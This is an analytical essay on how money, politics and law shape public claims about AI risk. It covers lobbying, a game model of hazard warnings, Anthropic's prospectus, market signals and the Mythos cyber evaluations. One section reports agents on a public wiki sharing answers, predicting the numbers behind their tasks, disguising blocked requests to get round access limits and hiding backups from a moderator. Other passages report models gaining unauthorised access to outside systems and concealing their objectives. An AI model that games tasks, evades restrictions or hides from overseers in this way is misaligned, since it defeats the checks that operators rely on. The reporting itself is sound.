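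AI companies and their investors have since started spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures date from at least eight months before the November midterm elections, so they leave out most of the campaign.

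Leading the Future says it wants one national set of AI rules instead of fifty. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Some of the ads against him attacked his past job at the data company Palantir and did not argue that AI was safe. If such campaigns work, other politicians may avoid the subject, and the public will hear less about AI risk even if no one tries to persuade them that the risk is low.

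The spending shows what the donors want, but not how dangerous they believe AI is. A donor might sincerely think the risks are small, or might think they are large but that state laws would do nothing about them. Anthropic's donation deserves the same caution, because the rules the company prefers could suit its business.

### Executives and investors who call the risks overblown

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that he had never worried about AI. "All it's doing is processing data," he said. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Huang owns roughly 3% of the company, so each $1 trillion of its market value is worth about $30 billion to him.

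In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen accused some of those warning about AI of seeking rules that would protect them from competition. But his own firm, which helps fund Leading the Future, invests in start-ups that such rules could hurt. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and in late 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. By then Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, so Bezos stood to gain from the success of a company whose chief executive was warning of catastrophe.

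Anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary tool can sell it with a clear conscience, so these men may well believe what they say. There is more direct evidence of a political motive in Mark Zuckerberg's case. According to *Genius Makers*, a history of AI by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop warning about AI. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Zuckerberg may also have thought Musk was wrong.

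Routine reassurance from people with a large stake in a technology is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and an executive with a large stake in it calls it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. His reassurance lowers the observer's estimate only to about 17%. If he raised an alarm instead, the estimate would rise to 50%, because he is four times as likely to raise one when the technology is dangerous as when it is safe.

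### The OpenAI wiki incident

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the decade before an AI agent first managed to write on it on 24 May 2026. Over the next month, agents posted there about 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names. They left about 1,000 more posts on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

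The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking up information on the web, and they used the wiki to pass each other answers. Some tried to work out the random numbers behind the questions to predict what would come next. Others shared ways around the restrictions on their internet access, including a trick that made a blocked request look like traffic to a permitted Microsoft address. They also used a set of "heartbeat" pages to track when their sessions were about to end.

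A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, so the agents made backups. On 19 June, one agent warned the others that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and directed them to a page whose name began with "ZZZ". Two days later, visitors on OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the wiki as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

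The public heard nothing about this for over ten weeks. In July OpenAI quickly disclosed a separate incident, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 10 August dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published on 2 September, acknowledged that both companies had supplied some information but called it insufficient.

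Outsiders found the wiki in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. With two colleagues, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. A prankster could have chosen the names, but the visits from OpenAI's network made a link to OpenAI much more likely.

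The group published its findings on 4 September. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Geo News carried the report as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Four people said some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look more widely into how its agents were behaving but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

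OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, described a more serious accusation, that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial about its lawyers does not address that accusation, and neither accusation has a named source.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed the incident and admitted that it had not told the public. It said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to discuss in system cards and similar publications, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach through its process for security incidents, but it saw the wiki as another example of misbehaviour already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6. The company said it was "past time" to set a standard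 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. According to Nolan, OpenAI's first statement did not reveal what it had known or when.

The lack of a disclosure standard explains some of the silence. No American law required disclosure, and Constantin points out that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents filling up a disused wiki don't clearly count as either. OpenAI had also published unflattering findings about its models before. In the week the story broke, it reported that the written reasoning of its new Astra model revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

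But a company can publish something without a standard, and the explanation is weaker for August than for June. By August, the Hugging Face breach had made the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a public concern. Representative Pat Ryan says that he and Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases and that it refused to answer. If company officials already knew about the wiki, they would almost certainly have seen that it was relevant to that question.

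The withheld information could also have changed people's estimate of the risk. A reader who knew only about the Hugging Face incident might have blamed the agents' behaviour on a test that asked models to hack. The agents on the wiki were looking up statistics, yet they colluded, dodged restrictions and hid from a moderator. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the findings suggested such behaviour was not confined to security tests. OpenAI's silence was therefore a case of deflation, whether or not anyone intended it.

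Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) later described agents using access codes that people had carelessly left online to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers stressed that the data was public and that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. Agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites a few days later. Nobody has confirmed that all of the sites are linked to OpenAI.

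Outsiders could investigate all this because the agents wrote on public websites with public logs. If the agents had used a server inside OpenAI, nobody outside the company would have known there was anything to disclose, and unravelling could not have started.

### Warnings that help a rival

A developer may also keep quiet about a danger because it fears how its competitors will react. Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable proof of a hazard in its own AI system, such as an ability to break into common software. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can repair the software. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

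The rival gains from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and the market is still open, but loses if the laboratory is not advanced. The confirmed hazard gives it some reason to hold back, because speeding up makes an accident more likely and the rival would suffer from one too. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least some cutoff, u.

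The laboratory gains b from warning, which includes the value of the defenders' repairs and any outside reward. It also bears the cost of checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. This cost varies from case to case, with every value between 0 and C equally likely. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses K_L. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose.

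Let x be the chance that the rival accelerates after a warning. A laboratory warns when its cost is below b minus its expected loss from that acceleration, so advanced laboratories report a share (b − K_H·x)/C of the hazards they find, and less advanced ones report (b − K_L·x)/C. Advanced laboratories lose more if the rival accelerates (K_H > K_L), so they stay silent more often, although their evidence is just as good.

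Suppose 60% of hazards occur at advanced laboratories (q = 0.6), and the rival's cutoff is 50% (u = 0.5). Let K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 5 and b = 1.5. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report 30% of their hazards. Of those warnings, 60% would come from advanced laboratories, which is above the cutoff, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would never warn, so every warning would come from a less advanced laboratory and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

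The equilibrium is between these extremes. The rival accelerates after 37.5% of warnings, advanced laboratories report 15% of their hazards, and less advanced ones report 22.5%. Out of 1,000 hazards, 600 are at advanced laboratories and 400 are at less advanced ones, and each group issues 90 warnings. A warning therefore has a 50% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory. This is the rival's cutoff, so the rival is indifferent between accelerating and waiting.

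If a government or foundation starts rewarding warnings and b rises to 2, advanced laboratories report 20% of their hazards and less advanced ones 30%, so each group issues 120 warnings. The rival accelerates after half of all these warnings. Warnings rise by a third, from 180 to 240, but accelerations rise from about 68 to 120.

The rival still thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory. If its behaviour had stayed the same, the reward would have drawn in proportionally more of the advanced laboratories, making warnings a stronger sign of progress, and the rival would have wanted to accelerate every time. Instead, it accelerates just often enough to discourage some advanced laboratories from warning, which keeps its estimate at 50%. An official who judged the scheme by the quality of the warnings, or by the mix of laboratories sending them, would see no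 change and could miss the faster race.

### When rewarding warnings makes accidents more likely

More warnings can still be worthwhile if the repairs they prompt reduce risk more than the race increases it. Ding assumes that a warning lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident, while acceleration raises it. Warnings reduce overall risk as long as x is smaller than the first effect divided by the second.

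Suppose a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, acceleration raises it by 5, and the laboratory would lose 20 in an accident. The repairs are then worth 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 to the laboratory, and any benefit above that is an outside reward. A less advanced laboratory loses only 20 × 0.05 = 1 from acceleration, through the added accident risk. An advanced one loses another 1 because its lead shrinks. These figures give the same K_L and K_H as before.

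| Outside reward | Total benefit (b) | Warnings per 1,000 hazards | Rival accelerates after | Change in expected accidents per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 48 | 10% of warnings | −0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 96 | 20% | −0.96 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 180 | 37.5% | −0.23 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 240 | 50% | +1.2 |

With these numbers, a small reward makes everyone safer because laboratories issue warnings they would otherwise withhold. A larger reward removes most of that gain, and the largest makes accidents more likely than if nobody could warn.

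Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model when there is no outside reward for warning. A laboratory that warns has to pay to check the evidence and may lose part of its lead. Its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident, so it warns only if the resulting repairs reduce the risk by more than a faster rival would increase it.

Publicity counts as an outside reward. If a warning attracts customers, recruits or investors, as critics of the industry say it does, the laboratory may issue it even when the rival's reaction makes everyone less safe. This can happen even if the hazard is real and the evidence is perfect. Ding's guarantee also fails if a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

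Private reporting can increase the share of hazards that laboratories report. Suppose the laboratory in the first example can also warn defenders confidentially, with a benefit of 1.3 instead of 1.5 because fewer defenders hear the warning. Advanced laboratories would then report some hazards confidentially, and the rival would accelerate after only 10% of public warnings. The share of hazards reported either publicly or confidentially would rise to 26% for advanced laboratories and 28% for the rest. But this works only if the confidential reports don't leak, and the public would have to trust that somebody was acting on them.

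### How far the model applies

The conclusion that advanced laboratories stay silent more often depends on the assumptions that they lose more when a rival speeds up and that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to speak. If the rival's cutoff were above q, even a randomly chosen hazard report would not lead it to accelerate, so warnings would not speed up the race.

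Other assumptions matter less. A reward would increase both warnings and acceleration even if the costs of reporting were not spread evenly. The rival's belief stays at exactly 50% only because the model has a single cutoff. If rivals had different costs, a reward would make warnings a somewhat stronger sign of progress, but rivals' faster reaction would still offset part of the change.

The model also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about the laboratory's progress, whereas real warnings often come with test scores. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the hazard. Ding concedes that the public record cannot show whether this announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. The best evidence that developers react to news of a rival's progress is OpenAI's report that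 it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This supports one step in Ding's argument, but the rumours were not safety warnings.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is silent to avoid speeding up a race or to avoid embarrassment. One clue is whether it informs regulators and affected parties in confidence, which a developer worried only about its rivals should be willing to do. In the wiki case, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, as Nolan noted. A report from June would be consistent with trying to avoid a race, but one filed after the Reuters story would not.

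## What investors gain, and what financial documents and prices show

AI developers depend on investors' money, which gives them a reason to say what investors like to hear. Shareholders gain when others come to believe that a company's models will be extremely capable, because such models could earn more. They lose when people expect expensive rules or lawsuits. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* adds that a safety problem can lead to higher security spending and lost trust among business customers.

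Many people share this interest without having chosen it. According to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI was the main driver of stock-market gains over the previous year, so anyone with a pension in ordinary share funds probably benefited.

### Why "powerful but manageable" is the profitable message

Suppose a company would be worth $2 trillion if its models could do most office work and $400 billion if they could not, and strict rules would halve its value in either case. The table shows how investors would value the company if they believed different messages about it.

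| Message investors accept | Chance the models are that capable | Chance of strict rules | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | $960 billion |
| Weak and harmless | 20% | 10% | $684 billion |
| Powerful and somewhat dangerous | 70% | 60% | $1,064 billion |
| Powerful and very dangerous | 70% | 90% | $836 billion |
| Powerful but manageable | 70% | 20% | $1,368 billion |

A warning can raise the company's value even if it makes strict rules more likely, but in this example the gain disappears once investors put the chance of strict rules above about 74%. Shareholders do best if everyone believes that the models are powerful and that the company has the danger under control.

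In 2026, Anthropic's founders gave investors a version of this message in a letter accompanying the company's first public sale of shares. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. They may well be right, but a company would want to send this message whether or not it had the danger under control, so the message is only weak evidence that the danger is under control.

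Some investors gain from bad news. A short seller, who borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, could in principle profit by exaggerating AI's dangers. But the best-known recent bets against AI companies rest on a different claim. In November 2025 Michael Burry, who made a fortune betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir. He argued that big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming their AI chips would last longer than was realistic. An investor like Burry has a reason to call AI overrated, which tends to make it sound less dangerous too.

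Investors in security and safety products gain from fear if customers think the products will help. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next big use, because AI speeds up attacks and companies will need AI to defend themselves. A few days later he praised the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, for speaking up, but said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. Nvidia gains if customers respond to a danger by buying more computing power, but it loses if governments slow development.

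Market commentators can also have a stake in the companies they cover. *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record*, Augment's detailed analysis of the planned share sale, includes a notice that Augment or its affiliates hold a position in Anthropic.

### Why a prospectus lists every risk

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something investors needed to know. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

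An executive who talks about extinction in a speech takes a much smaller legal risk than a company that describes it in a financial filing. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that Anthropic risked unusually little by discussing existential risk until it had to do so under liability. That is true, but liability mostly deters companies from leaving risks out. A company that lists a danger that never arrives has little to fear, because investors who bought despite the warning have lost no money because of it.

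SEC rules require companies to disclose their material risks, but not how likely each one is. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything that might go wrong, and readers can't tell which risks the company considers likely.

Courts are stricter when a company warns that something could happen and it already has. Facebook warned investors in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this. A prospectus's statements about past events are therefore usually more informative than its statements about what could happen.

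### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic's risk section had 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600 when it went public as Facebook in 2012, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

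Length is a poor measure of danger, though. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people expect its products to cause human extinction. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as a shortage of computing power, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

In the sentence of its SEC filing that drew the most attention, Anthropic writes that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). This sentence would be true even if all those concerns were mistaken. It also gives no probability, although Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include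 human extinction*, 2026).

Anthropic's employees had already voiced these fears in public, so even a company that thought them absurd would have been unwise to omit them. The sentence is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether AI could cause extinction.

Other passages are harder to explain as routine caution. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It added that Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. These admissions are partly against Anthropic's interest, since it sells itself on safety and gains little by making them.

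The prospectus also says that during cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the account is more credible in a prospectus than it would be in an interview, because a false statement in a prospectus could lead to lawsuits.

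Anthropic also warned that it could lose customers over its political disputes. It had refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal put revenue at risk, so it is good evidence that Anthropic objects to those uses, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the company fears that AI could cause human extinction.

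Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly so that the company would sound normal. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it said little about the risks to anyone other than investors. Much of this is due to the law, under which a prospectus's risk factors are supposed to cover threats to the investment. The prospectus describes even a failure of safety measures as something that "could adversely affect our business".

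### Whether the warnings commit the company to anything

A sceptic can object that none of these warnings obliges Anthropic to change its behaviour. The company told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, but it remains free to let that happen. If investors lose money as a result, the company can say it warned them.

But the warnings do restrict what Anthropic can plausibly say later. It has written that people have already circumvented its safeguards, so it would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen another failure. A prospectus that protects the company against its shareholders can therefore help people harmed by the company's products. The prospectus also makes it harder for shareholders to complain if the company gives up revenue for safety, though it doesn't require the company to do so.

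Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the whole industry did. A month later the company unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In this case the company acted more cautiously than its prospectus had suggested.

Other companies' documents are mostly milder. Microsoft's annual report for 2024 warned of flawed algorithms, biased data and offensive output. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but on its website in 2023 it advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its risk factors. If so, legal caution can't be the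 whole explanation, because SpaceX's Elon Musk has also warned about AI for more than a decade. The difference probably reflects the companies' habits and lawyers more than how dangerous their models are.

The warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion and valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Investors may have taken the warnings as a sign of powerful technology, heard them all before, or skipped the risk factors, as many investors do.

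### Penalties for false claims about AI

American authorities have punished companies for AI washing, which means claiming to use AI that they did not have. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000. Delphia had advertised that it used clients' data in an AI system that helped choose investments, but it had no such system.

Presto Automation told investors that its voice system removed the need for restaurant staff to take drive-through orders. In January 2025, the SEC found that most orders had needed human help. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

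None of the known cases concerns a company that overstated how dangerous its AI was. One reason is that a warning about what AI "could" do is very hard to prove false. Investigators can count the orders a machine took without help, but they can't show that a model would never have caused a catastrophe.

The victims of an exaggerated danger are also harder to find. Someone who buys shares because of an invented capability loses money when the truth comes out. An exaggerated danger is more likely to hurt someone who sold shares too cheaply, a rival that faces needless rules, or a customer who bought protection against the wrong threat. American securities law protects deceived sellers as well as buyers, but they would have to prove that the company knew it was exaggerating.

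A false warning could still lead to an AI-washing case if it contained a false claim about capability. Suppose a developer invented a list of software flaws and claimed its model had found them, to show how dangerous the model was. The developer would be lying about what the model could do, much as Nate's founder allegedly lied about his company's technology. Some newer laws, including California's, also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk itself.

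### Share prices after warnings

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk expressed support. When American markets opened on Monday, chip stocks fell sharply. Nvidia lost 3.4%, or $177 billion in market value, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML lost 7.3%, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股* (2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

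Investors' preference for Microsoft over Nvidia makes more sense if they expected technology companies to spend less on chips, which would hurt the sellers and save the buyers money. A sudden fear of catastrophe would have given them no reason to prefer Microsoft. Emmanuel Cau of Barclays similarly described the question for investors as whether spending would fall for the sake of safety.

Even this explanation accounts for only part of the day's trading. The Korean outlet iNews24 reported that oil was above $100 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a major pipeline, and that traders saw a 92% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. The fall was also modest by recent standards. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell 147 points, or about 0.6%. In August, after forecasting higher revenue, Nvidia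 had gained $442 billion in market value in one day, two and a half times what it lost after the call for a slowdown.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening of trading on 30 November, after it announced the training delay. Investors may have concluded that a model worth delaying must be powerful, or that a careful company was less likely to suffer an expensive accident. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nolan (2026) described these rumours in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts doubted them.

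The rise makes such delays less convincing as costly signals, because even an insincere company might delay a model if it expected its shares to jump. Anthropic could not have known how the market would react this time. But it and its rivals have now seen one example, so the prospect of investors' approval will give them slightly more reason to announce future delays.

Share prices are least useful as evidence about the most extreme risk, human extinction. Suppose investors believed AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Selling their shares would not help them, because the cash would be worthless if that happened. They would still want the investments that did best in the other 90% of cases, which might well be shares in AI companies. A high share price therefore doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely.

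### What insurers can reveal

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a danger and lose customers if they overestimate it, so their prices can be more informative than speeches. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude some AI-related claims from policies. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

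An insurer may exclude a risk because many claims could arrive at once, even if it doesn't expect that to happen. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million, with little variation. If all the companies use the same AI model and one flaw would affect them all, there is a 99% chance that the insurer pays nothing and a 1% chance that it owes $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with $200 million in reserves can sell the policies only in the first case.

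Exclusions therefore suggest that insurers are worried about many claims arriving at once, or can't estimate the risk at all. A premium would reveal more because it contains an estimate of the probability, though it would cover only losses up to the policy's limit. An insurer has no reason to charge for extinction risk, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### The argument from interest rates

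Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way around this problem in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect AI to make them so much richer that they will need the money less later. Either belief leads them to save less and borrow more, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

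In a simple version of the model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + h + γg. Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. If AI were safe and growth reached 10%, the rate would be 11%.

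The three economists first published the argument in January 2023, when long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformation within the next few decades.

An investor who disagreed could profit before any catastrophe, as soon as other investors changed their minds. If long-term real rates then rose from 3% to 8%, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose about three-quarters of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But other investors might change their minds too late, and few funds can afford to hold a losing position for decades. Rates may therefore be low only because most investors have not thought seriously about AI.

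The method also can't distinguish hope from fear, because real interest rates rise whether investors expect AI to cure diseases or to kill everyone. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields mostly fell. In a simple model, this would happen if investors had lowered their estimate of growth or the probability they assign to extreme outcomes, good or bad.

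By September 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds had briefly passed 5%, its highest level since October 2023. That figure includes expected inflation, and with oil above $100 a barrel, investors had many reasons unrelated to AI to demand a higher yield.

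## The Claude Mythos warning of April 2026, claim by claim

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public because the model was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of severe flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and warned that the consequences "could be severe".

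This announcement combined several claims, though people have tended to accept or reject it as a whole. Anthropic said that Mythos was far better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting software flaws. It also implied that other models could not do the same, and that releasing Mythos would be dangerous. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

### What Anthropic offered and what it withheld

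Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. The defenders included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other launch partners, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

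The scheme also made commercial sense. It got some of the world's largest companies to try an expensive new product, and Anthropic could tell investors so. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it paid only for the computing, not the list price.

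Before Anthropic published its prospectus in October, StationLM's podcast summary *Anthropic’s Mythos Dilemma, Violence Against AI, Tokenmaxxing at Meta* described a "death race" between Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public. In August, Anthropic added Claude Mythos's successor to Claude Security, a product for business customers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

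Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the flaws Mythos had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that over 99% of them were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. It admits that withholding them made some of its claims difficult to verify.

To make up for this, they published hashes of some of the withheld reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can reconstruct the document from it. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the reported flaw is serious, or even that it exists.

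The figure of "thousands" was partly an estimate. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were equally good, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. They stated that condition in their technical post, but the main announcement left it out.

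### Exploiting flaws

Exploiting a flaw means using it to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed, such as running an attacker's program. This takes different skills from finding the flaw, and many real flaws are of little use to an attacker. One of the three examples in Anthropic's announcement was a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

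In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting software flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code, while Mythos succeeded 181 times.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from harder tests that academic researchers then built. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. Mythos gained full control of that software through 21 of them. No other model did so with the standard tools, though one other model did it twice with proprietary tools. ExploitGym, from a group of universities, contains 898 known flaws. Mythos exploited 157, with two hours for each, while Opus 4.6 exploited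 15.

Anthropic supported the development of both tests and ran the trials of its own models. But it gave the full ExploitBench transcripts to the researchers, who verified the scores, so it could not easily have exaggerated those results. The main ExploitGym trials were run with some standard security protections switched off, so they are a weaker guide to attacks on real systems.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its score was roughly the level the trend would reach in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

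The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the takeover would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

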